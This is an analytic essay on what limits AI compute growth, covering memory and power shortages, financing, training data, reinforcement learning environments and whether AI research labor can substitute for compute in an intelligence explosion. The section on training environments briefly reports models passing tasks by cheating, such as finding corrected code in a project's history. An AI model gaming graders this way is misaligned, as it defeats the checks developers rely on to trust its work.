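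### Memory and power in autumn 2026

In October 2026, SK Hynix warned that the memory shortage could last through 2030. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that long-term agreements cover more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* (Schoon, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the company is sold out through 2029. In July, its chief executive had said that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).

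The company's accounts are better evidence than its predictions. In the third quarter it made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%. Buyers would not keep paying prices this high if they could buy HBM or ordinary memory elsewhere.

The case for power also grew stronger in the autumn. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) describes a report by Goldman Sachs and takes its title from one of the bank's bankers. In the United States, the median new grid connection takes about five years from application to operation. Since January, developers had canceled or significantly delayed 86 data center projects, 76 of them because of local opposition. In November, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026). An executive at the insurance broker Marsh told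 Arshad that 50–60% of projects would probably miss the one-to-two-year schedules developers were counting on.

Most of this evidence concerns connections, permits and local consent. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that America has enough electricity for its data centers but has difficulty delivering it where they need it. That would explain why both accounts can be right, since a cloud company that reserved its power in 2020 can be waiting for chips while a developer that applied last year waits for a grid connection. Much of the new power supply for 2031 depends on applications that companies are making now, so the delays reported this autumn matter more for the end of the decade than for 2027.

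### When a faster-growing input stops binding

The input that limits compute now may not be the one that limits it in 2030. Suppose memory makers can supply HBM for 10 million chips this year and increase that by 60% a year, while new power can support 15 million chips this year and grows by 30% a year. Memory is the limit at first, but power becomes the limit after about two years. These numbers are invented, but the growth rates are plausible. In 2024 SK Hynix projected that demand for HBM would grow 60% a year. Gillett cites a projection of 100 GW of AI power worldwide in 2030, up from 30 GW at the end of 2025, which is growth of a little under 30% a year.

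| Year | Chips that memory supports (millions) | Chips that power supports (millions) | Usable chips (millions) | Binding input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | Memory |
| 1 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 16.0 | Memory |
| 2 | 25.6 | 25.4 | 25.4 | Power, barely |
| 3 | 41.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | Power |
| 4 | 65.5 | 42.8 | 42.8 | Power |

The two lines cross when 10 × 1.6ᵗ = 15 × 1.3ᵗ, so

t = ln(15/10) / ln(1.6/1.3) ≈ 1.95 years

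A forecaster who extrapolated the first two years, when usable chips grew by about 60% a year, would expect 65.5 million in year 4, which is 50% more than power would support. A one-at-a-time sweep run in year 0 would show no gain from increasing power, and one run in year 3 would show no gain from increasing memory.

The date of the crossing is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | Crossing |
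|---|---|
| None | 1.95 years |
| Memory starts at 12 million chips | 1.1 years |
| Memory starts at 8 million chips | 3.0 years |
| Memory grows 80% a year | 1.2 years |
| Memory grows 40% a year | 5.5 years |
| Power grows 50% a year | 6.3 years |

When the two inputs grow at similar rates, a small error in either rate moves the estimated crossing date by years, because the formula divides by the logarithm of the ratio of their growth factors. Forecasters do make errors of this size. TSMC had announced 60% growth in CoWoS capacity for 2025, but capacity grew by nearly 90%.

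### Growth rates without levels

In this example, power grows more slowly throughout but does not limit compute supply for nearly two years. A teaching calculator from Stanford instead treats the slowest-growing input as the current bottleneck. It lists yearly growth in four inputs (chip production 45%, memory bandwidth 28%, energy capacity 15% and networks 35%), labels energy the bottleneck, and gives 15% as the growth of compute supply. Its notes cite Liebig's law of the minimum.

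But Liebig's law concerns amounts, and the calculator compares growth rates. For year 0 of the invented example, its output would be power as the binding input and growth of 30%, when memory is binding and usable chips are growing by 60%. The slowest-growing input does eventually bind if the rates never change, but the calculator doesn't include each input's starting slack, so it can't show whether that takes two months or 20 years.

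The calculator's rates also use different units. Chips are measured by total computing power, memory by bandwidth on each generation of chip, and energy by electrical capacity. To compare energy with chips, an analyst has to account for gains in computing per watt. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, so 15% more power supports 1.15 × 1.40 = 1.61 times as much compute. With the 28% a year that Epoch AI used in 2024, it supports 1.47 times as much. In both cases the compute that energy can support grows faster than chip production, so energy would no longer be the calculator's bottleneck. The notes describe the calculator as a teaching toy that leaves out such links, so it illustrates the minimum fairly well but is a poor guide to the actual bottleneck.

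The growth rates quoted in news reports also don't prove that power is binding. Arshad cites an analysis by the insurance broker Howden, which found that power supplied to US data centers had grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity grew by 2%. Data centers took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so growth of 19% requires another 0.95% of the grid in the next year, a little under half of what the grid adds. If both rates continue, by about 2031 the yearly growth in data centers' power use will exceed everything the grid adds.

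Howden's comparison points to a limit about five years away on these figures. The limit would come sooner if other users also need more electricity or if the data centers cluster in a few regions, and later if companies build their own generators.

### What moves the limit

The weakest assumption in the crossing calculation is that growth rates stay constant. When a component is scarce, its price rises, its makers expand, and its supply grows faster until something else is scarcer. High prices also draw supply away from other uses before anyone builds a new factory. Much of the growth in HBM between 2023 and 2024 came from production lines that had been making ordinary memory. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, so the switch has left phone, PC and game console makers short of memory.

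New capacity takes longer, and how much longer depends on the component. Epoch AI estimated these lead times in 2025:

| What a lab needs | Scale of its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
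| A major upgrade to an existing chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in the scale of a compute cluster adds about a year to its lead time. Epoch AI argued that these longer lead times would soon slow the growth of labs' compute, pushing a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. The slowdown has not yet shown up in the largest sites. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. That measure covers one site, not a lab's whole stock, and companies can shorten lead times when they want to. The Colossus data center took 122 days to build instead of the usual one to two years.

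Lead times also make it likely that suppliers will build too much. A memory maker that orders a factory during a shortage may open it after the shortage ends. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the risk of overcapacity, and suppliers seem wary of it. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity this year, about a third more than last year, and to return 100 trillion won to shareholders. Although much of the shareholder return comes from a one-off investment gain, the company has enough money to expand further, so caution or construction time probably limits its expansion.

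Governments can change the limit on compute supply within weeks. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls closed that market. The controls left more HBM for American chip designers and less for Chinese ones. The United States now licenses some exports of Nvidia's H200 to China on the condition that they do not reduce the capacity available to American customers. Checking that condition requires working out which of the exported chips' components are scarce.

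New designs change how much of each input a chip needs. The B300 has more than twice the memory of the H200, which carries 141 gigabytes, so the same stock of HBM is enough for fewer than half as many chips. If HBM supply grows by 60% in a year and memory per chip grows by 30%, there is enough memory for only 23% more chips. The move to Rubin, which uses N3, has a similar effect on logic. Each of these designs does more work per chip, so fewer chips can still provide more compute, and an analyst who counts chips will overstate the shortage.

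### Can the industry keep paying?

A shortage of money would slow the whole compute supply chain at once. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion to the program. Of this, $34.5 billion is for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips (TPUs), and $15.2 billion is for five data centers with 1.43 GW of capacity.

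To finance the chips, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the equipment, and the chip company Broadcom covers most remaining losses on $30 billion of the loans. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment. Google gives similar support to the data centers. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute.

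The Information, a technology news outlet, has described capital as the primary bottleneck in an article about a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that 1 GW of capacity can cost $50 billion, which is close to the roughly $45 billion per GW in loans for Anthropic. But the borrowers differ, as Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda rent out computing power and are much smaller than Google. Anthropic borrowed so much because two large suppliers wanted its business enough to share the risk. A company without such backers may well be limited by money before it is limited by the supply of chips.

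The industry is also approaching a financial limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Investment in data centers and computing equipment made up 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%. Four more doublings would bring that share to 22%, which is hard to imagine without a very large economic return.

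Goldman expects about $7.6 trillion of spending on computing, data centers and power between 2026 and 2031. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If the two figures cover roughly the same things, Goldman's total implies that spending will grow by only about 10% a year. Growth in compute would then have to come mostly from cheaper and more efficient chips.

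Investors' willingness to fund compute can also change much faster than power plants can be built. SK Hynix's shares lost just over half their value between mid-2026 and late October, despite record profits, as investors worried about returns and delays in data center construction. The company postponed the stock market listing of its American subsidiary Solidigm, citing market volatility. A forecaster can reasonably project power from the grid connections and plants already under way, but willingness to lend could become the binding limit within a few months.

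## Is data a binding input?

A lab with all the chips and power it wanted would still need data to train on. Of the four limits on training runs in Epoch AI's 2024 study, the data limit had the widest range of estimates. The highest estimate was more than 3,000 times the lowest, compared with 100 times for power. The range for data was wide partly because nobody knew how much images and video would add to text.

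### Why bigger training runs need more text

Language models do most of their learning from text in pretraining, where they practice predicting the next token. Their error at this is called loss. In 2022, DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula of this form:

loss = floor + a/Nᵐ + b/Dⁿ

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), D is the number of tokens of text, and the other letters are constants. A larger model shrinks only the first fraction, and more text shrinks only the second. If the two exponents were equal, this would be the CES function from the first section with ρ = −m. The fitted exponents were both about 0.3, which gives a σ of about 0.77. Model size and text are therefore complements, though far from the strict minimum, where only the scarcer input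 matters.

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. Hoffmann's team found that a lab gets the lowest loss from a given amount of compute, C, with about 20 tokens for each parameter, so

D = √(20 × C / 6)

When training compute quadruples, the amount of training text and the number of parameters should each double. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size that had used the same compute. Labs had been building models too large for their datasets, and after Chinchilla they wanted much more text.

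### Estimating the stock of text

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, compared the growth of datasets with the amount of text in existence. They expected labs to use up high-quality English text in 2024. Lower-quality text would last until about 2032 if datasets kept growing at their past rate, or 2040 if they grew only as fast as affordable compute would justify. Based on a poll of colleagues, they still gave only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

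Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, moved the date to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page holds some 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes about four bytes, which makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. They also ran a simulation that drew each quantity from a range, and its median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

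Much web text is too low in quality to help. Villalobos and colleagues judged that labs could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. But a model keeps learning when it reads the same text again, and they counted repetition as worth up to five times the original text. They estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, which is roughly a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens counted three times. The largest known datasets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year.

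The 2022 estimate of the stock of high-quality text was only 10 trillion tokens. It assumed that half of good training text had to come from books, papers and other curated sources, but later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better. The later estimate was 30 times larger, but the projected date of running out of text moved by only four years, because a dataset that grows 2.4-fold a year grows 30-fold in 3.9 years. At that growth rate, a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by 2.6 years.

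The date when text runs out also depends on how labs train. Companies with many users often train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla recipe uses, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If labs train on five times the recipe's number of tokens per parameter, the text runs out in 2027, and at 100 times it would have run out in 2025.

Paying people to write more would not help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

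Text had probably not run out by late 2026. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) puts the largest datasets at tens of trillions of tokens and cites an Epoch AI estimate that dataset sizes have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace, datasets of 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would have grown to around 300 trillion by now, so growth has slowed. Dataset sizes alone can't show whether this is because labs are short of good new text or because they have found better uses for their compute.

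After the text ran out, a lab could still make progress by training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could eventually match the gain from a 100-fold increase in compute under the Chinchilla recipe. At fourfold growth a year, that is a little over three years of normal scaling. However, each further gain would take more compute than the last, and the total gain would approach a ceiling.

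### The forecasters who expected small models

Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought that text was already the binding input. In the rationales that Hadshar collected, one team used the Chinchilla result to argue that there would not be enough text to train models with more than about 100 billion parameters well. The team concluded that labs would build smaller models and use less compute in the near term.

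Chinchilla's recipe of 20 tokens per parameter calls for 2 trillion tokens to train a model with 100 billion parameters. Meta exceeded that ratio with Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 37 per parameter. Training it took nearly 70 times as much compute as training Chinchilla, and GPT-4 probably took more than 30 times as much.

The team had the right ratio but underestimated how much text was available. They seem to have treated the datasets that labs were using in 2022 as all the text there was, when labs had just had little reason to collect more. A forecaster on another team also expected text-based systems to stall, but doubted that the stall would last, because video and other kinds of data had more room to grow.

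### How labs loosened the constraint

The internet holds around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI guessed that an image or a second of video would equal about 22 tokens of text, which adds roughly 440 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the web has in text. It expected that non-text media might triple the available data, allowing training runs about ten times larger. But with demand for data growing 2.4-fold a year, tripling the supply postpones a shortage by only 15 months.

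Synthetic data could extend the supply further, but generating it takes compute. Suppose a lab uses its current model to write the training text for a new model with ten times the training compute. The new model should have about 3.2 times as many parameters. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. To bring the text up to the quality the larger model needs, the current model reasons step by step, which Epoch AI assumed would take ten times as much compute. Writing each token then takes 2 × 10 / 3.2 ≈ 6 FLOP per parameter of the new model, about the same as training on it.

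Synthetic data would therefore double the compute for the training run. If compute is growing fourfold a year, the lab loses six months, a much smaller setback than running out of data. Epoch AI called this calculation very speculative, and in 2024 no lab had shown that synthetic data worked for pretraining a frontier model. Models that learn repeatedly from their own output can also drift toward bland, unrealistic text. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, because a lab can generate many attempts and keep only the correct ones.

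In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader such as a set of software tests scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever the successful attempts did. The current wave began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The Chinchilla formula predicts pretraining loss, so it could not have predicted this gain, and a forecast based on text data alone would have missed it.

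### Are training environments the scarce data now?

A reinforcement learning task needs an environment, which is the software the model acts in, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website. Early in 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and companies that build environments, and described making good environments and tasks as "a key bottleneck". Their interviewees worried most about tasks that a model can pass by cheating. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find the corrected code in the project's later history.

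Difficulty matters too, because training compares attempts at the same task, and a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested discarding a task once the rate reached about 70%. Text stays useful for training better models, but tasks become too easy as models improve, so labs need a steady supply of harder ones.

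Tasks are cheap compared with the compute that labs spend on them. Most cost between $200 and $2,000. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the compute cost of a task with 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per training run

If a lab reuses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading labs to pay more for them, and $15 per million tokens is closer to a retail price than to a lab's own cost. Its argument that a bad task wastes compute worth about as much as the task still holds at somewhat lower figures.

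Total spending also suggests that data is not the bottleneck. According to The Information, Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year after September 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. So Anthropic probably spends a few cents on environments for every dollar it spends on compute. Villalobos and colleagues expected labs to spend more on data than on compute if data became the bottleneck, and that has not happened.

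But spending understates the importance of an input that labs cannot buy freely. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue was limited by how fast it could produce tasks of the required quality, which means its customers wanted more than it could supply. A founder also said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

Supply can grow quickly, though. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments, and they don't need factories that take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI systems could also help design future environments. The number of tasks may not need to grow as fast as compute. Mechanize cites an estimate that the text a model produces in each attempt is growing fivefold a year, while Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold. If reinforcement learning takes a constant share of that spending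 and the price of a token halves each year, the lab can use 4 / (5 × ½) = 1.6 times as many tasks each year. Longer tasks are harder to build and grade, so the work involved will grow faster than the number of tasks.

Good reinforcement learning environments are probably a binding input for some skills over a few months, especially skills that are hard to grade automatically. The evidence that they limit AI progress as a whole is much weaker, and comes largely from people who sell environments. No one has published an equivalent of the Chinchilla recipe for reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot calculate how many tasks a training run needs.

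### Data in forecasting models

The AI Futures Model has no such calculation either. It assumes data keeps pace with algorithms, which is partly why Lifland manually moves its dates later. He thinks data could be more or less of a constraint than the model implies, and guesses that including it would delay the Automated Coder a little, mainly if labs can't fully rely on synthetic data. His adjustment improves the date but gives no way to compare data with the model's other inputs.

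Cunningham and colleagues made data a separate input to capability, alongside training compute and software efficiency. Their equations also include a loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more data. To use these equations, a forecaster needs the elasticity of capability to data, but labs publish almost nothing about what they spend on data. When Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into their model, they used only effective compute and left out data.

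Researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on data. Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most of it helps models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage unlikely, but Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of it is progress in data. If Millidge is right, a data shortage would slow the growth of measured software efficiency. A sensitivity sweep would then attribute the slowdown to algorithms, and a lab that relied on this result might hire researchers when it needed better tasks.

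The invented forecast from the second section shows what a sweep misses when a model leaves data out. The milestone needs six more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and growth of 1.00 a year reaches it in six years. Now suppose that existing data can support only the first three, and that new data adds support for another 0.3 a year. The lab then reaches the milestone only when both compute and data allow it:

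years to milestone = max(6 / 1.00, (6 − 3) / 0.3) = 10

| Assumption | Range | Years, data left out | Years, data included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending growth | 0.1 to 0.6 | 8.6 to 5.0 | 10.0 throughout |
| Algorithmic growth | 0.3 to 0.6 | 7.1 to 5.2 | 10.0 throughout |
| Hardware growth | 0.1 to 0.2 | 6.3 to 5.7 | 10.0 throughout |
| Requirement | 4 to 9 | 4.0 to 9.0 | 4.0 to 20.0 |
| Growth in data | 0.2 to 0.6 | 6.0 throughout | 15.0 to 6.0 |

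Spending has the longest bar of the three sources of growth in the original model, but changing it has no effect once data binds. Wider ranges or Sobol indices would not reveal this mistake, because the original formula has no term for data and its output does not change with data at any combination of input values.

The forecaster can fix this without measuring data precisely. In this example, data stops delaying the milestone once it grows faster than 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so the forecaster only needs to judge whether growth will be above or below that rate.

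## Can more or better researchers make up for a shortage of compute?

A lab that cannot get enough chips can try to make better use of the ones it has by hiring more researchers, hiring better ones or giving research work to AI. How far this helps depends mainly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experiment compute. If σ is 1 or more, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute, but if σ is well below 1, extra labor soon adds almost nothing and compute becomes the binding input.

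### A hundred times the labor

Suppose AI gives a lab 100 times as much research labor while its experiment compute stays the same. If the inputs have equal weights and start at one unit each, Cobb-Douglas gives a research output of √100 = 10. CES with ρ = −0.155, the median estimate in the AI Futures Model, gives

(½ × 100^(−0.155) + ½)^(−1/0.155) ≈ 6.7

The last two columns of this table give the percentage gain from 1% more of each input once the lab has the extra labor:

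| Function | σ | Output | Ceiling with unlimited labor | Gain from 1% more labor | Gain from 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 10.0 | None | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| CES, ρ = −0.155 | 0.87 | 6.7 | 88 | 0.33% | 0.67% |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| Minimum | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0% | 1% |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* interprets the ceiling as the fastest that AI software could improve if a lab had unlimited AI researchers but no more chips. Its example uses ρ = −0.2, which puts the ceiling at 32 with equal weights. Moving ρ from −0.155 to −0.2 cuts the ceiling by almost two thirds.

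The weights matter as well. METR's model uses a labor share of 0.12 to 0.35, so under Cobb-Douglas, 100 times the labor produces only 1.7 to 5.0 times the output. With a share of 0.12, Cobb-Douglas predicts a smaller gain from that increase than ρ = −1 with equal weights does, even though Cobb-Douglas has no ceiling.

Reasonable arguments support both high and low values of σ. With more labor, a lab can design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before they waste a run, and test ideas at a small scale first. But it eventually has to find out whether an idea works in a large model. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, found uncertainty about how far many small experiments could replace a large one, because some algorithms work only at large scale.

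### Two answers from the same data

The main attempt to measure σ comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They reasoned that a lab trying to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher when chips get cheaper relative to wages, and that the size of the shift reveals σ:

ln(compute / researchers) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

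If the relative price of compute halves and labs respond by using four times as much of it per researcher, σ is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2.

The dataset had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute came from cloud rental rates. The staff numbers did not separate researchers from people in operations.

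None of the sources gave experiment compute for each lab and year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same lab and year, in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. If the ratio were wrong but constant, the error would change the constant in the regression but not the estimate of σ. If the ratio changed over the decade, the estimate of σ could be wrong.

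The regression gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that compute and labor are strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because labs may need larger experiments as their models grow. This version divides experiment compute by training compute to get the number of frontier-scale training runs that the experiment compute could support. It gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in theory, but the estimate is not statistically different from 0, the theoretical minimum.

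The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves, and a lab with constant staff and wages buys four times as much for experiments. By the first version, σ is 2. But the lab's largest training run has also become four times bigger, so the lab can afford only as many frontier-scale experiments as before. Each one costs twice as much, because it uses four times the compute at half the price. The number of experiments per researcher did not change when the price of an experiment doubled, so by the second version σ is 0.

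The data cannot show which version is right. Experiment compute is assumed to be a third of training compute every year, so the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

They also offer an argument against the first version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Whitfill and Wu had calculated experiment compute from training compute, so the second regression has the same quantity on both sides. That would probably change the estimate even if the first version were right.

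The first estimate is not very stable either. It is 1.49 using only the years from 2020 onward, and 0.89 using a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means that extra labor does run into a ceiling. The 0.89 estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so it is also consistent with Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1). In the second version, σ stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 in all of their checks.

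More observations of the same kind might not help much in separating the effects of labor and compute, because chips got cheaper, training runs got bigger and staff grew over the same years. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, though they expect this to be expensive.

### Setting σ by judgment

The AI Futures Project relied mostly on its own judgment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) acknowledges that only some of the model's parameter values rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. With the project's default values, the part of the model that combines labor and compute is

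research effort = taste × (a × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a) × (L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is experiment compute, L is coding labor and a is a weight. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 mean that doubling an input less than doubles the useful work, because parallel workers or experiments partly duplicate one another. A hundred times the coding labor therefore counts as only ten times. With equal weights and ρ = −0.155, research effort rises 2.9-fold, compared with 6.7-fold without the exponents.

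To choose these values, the forecasters asked how quickly research would go if, for example, a lab had ten times the compute or unlimited coding labor. Their 90% interval for research speed with unlimited coding labor was 2 to 201 times the present speed. If the inputs had equal weights, ρ would be −1 for a ceiling of 2 and −0.13 for a ceiling of 201. The interval therefore includes both the case where a hundred times the labor at most doubles output and the case where the model behaves much like Cobb-Douglas.

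The project also polled researchers on other questions. In late 2024 it asked four researchers at frontier labs how much AI was speeding up their whole company, and their answers came to about 1.1 to 1.2 times. The model assumes that the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the research taste of the median one, or a factor of about 1.5 per standard deviation. A poll of 12 people suggested that this factor was about the same near the top of the profession as across the whole upper half. Twelve answers about human researchers are weak evidence that the pattern extends to AI far better than any human.

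Thomas Kwa of METR chose Cobb-Douglas for METR's model. He asked Lifland why the AI Futures Project had not done the same, since its plausible range for ρ included 0, which is Cobb-Douglas. Lifland objected that Cobb-Douglas allows infinite progress if compute becomes infinite while labor stays constant. Kwa did not find this so implausible. He reasoned that with infinite compute, a lab might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, and could then take months to develop algorithms that would take people billions of years with today's compute.

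Kwa's more practical argument was that the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period the model covers. For a tenfold change, the choice of production function hardly matters, since output rises 3.2-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 2.9-fold with ρ = −0.155 and equal weights. For a hundredfold change the gap is larger, with output rising 10-fold and 6.7-fold respectively. Kwa found that the choice affects the fastest scenarios most, and that the ratio stays near its present level in scenarios reaching 99% automation around 2034. Cobb-Douglas is therefore a safer assumption for slow forecasts than for those with a sudden jump in AI labor.

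Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider such a jump. They imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labor. They assume a σ of 1 and, drawing partly on surveys of researchers, expect software progress to speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Under Cobb-Douglas, an eightfold gain from 900 times the labor means a labor exponent of about 0.31, close to the one-third share of training costs that went to salaries in the estimate cited earlier. Factors of 2 and 32 would mean exponents of 0.10 and 0.51.

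### When the feedback loop stalls

Forecasters disagree about whether the feedback loop between AI research labor and better software could keep speeding up while compute stayed fixed. Whitfill and Wu derived conditions for the case where AI can fully replace human researchers. β is METR's difficulty exponent, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work among researchers. The last column uses λ = 1 and a labor weight of 0.35, the top of METR's range.

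| σ | Progress keeps accelerating if | Part of METR's range for β (0.3 to 1) that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 | None |
| Exactly 1 | λ × labor's weight > β | 0.3 to 0.35 |
| Above 1 | λ > β | Everything below 1 |

A negative β would mean that improvements get easier to find as software gets better, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. These conditions describe the loop's long-run behavior. If σ is a little below 1 and the ceiling is 88 times the present speed, research could become much faster before it slowed down.

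Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a production function. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities exceeds 1:

return to research effort × elasticity of research effort to AI capability × elasticity of capability to software efficiency > 1

A shortage of any input can stall the loop between AI capability and AI research by weakening one of its links. If AI cannot do some part of research, such as choosing directions, a shortage of people weakens the link from capability to research effort. A shortage of compute for experiments or for running AI researchers weakens the same link. Too little data or training compute limits how much capability rises when software improves. By Amdahl's law, progress can also stall if AI improves only some algorithms.

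In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues take the return to research effort as 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year. They estimate the elasticity of capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, to software efficiency at 6.5. The feedback loop between AI capability and AI research then sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 1 / 6.5 ≈ 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain after a 16-point rise in the index, or about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They put the gains reported by 349 technical workers in a METR (2026) survey at 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point over the same 16 points.

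The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast software efficiency grows. If it grows tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, and research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research effort is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. Anthropic's 9% would then be enough, though 2–4% still would not.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides AI research into tasks. It defines capability as the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much research a unit of compute yields on the tasks AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the lab spreads a fixed supply of AI labor over more tasks, and total output cannot exceed what all its human and AI researchers could do together.

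The paper calculates a return for each kind of improvement, and the loop needs both to exceed 1. The inputs are continuous yearly growth rates:

efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Here 0.92 is the growth in efficiency, 0.86 is the growth in research staff, and 1.93 is the growth in AI's time horizon. Software, as opposed to compute, accounts for 0.46 of the growth in time horizon. The factor 1.31 converts a longer horizon into a smaller share of tasks that only people can do, and 0.61 is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

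The efficiency return is the smaller of the two returns in 80% of the paper's simulations, so efficiency is probably the binding constraint in this model. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, while learning σ would remove only 2%.

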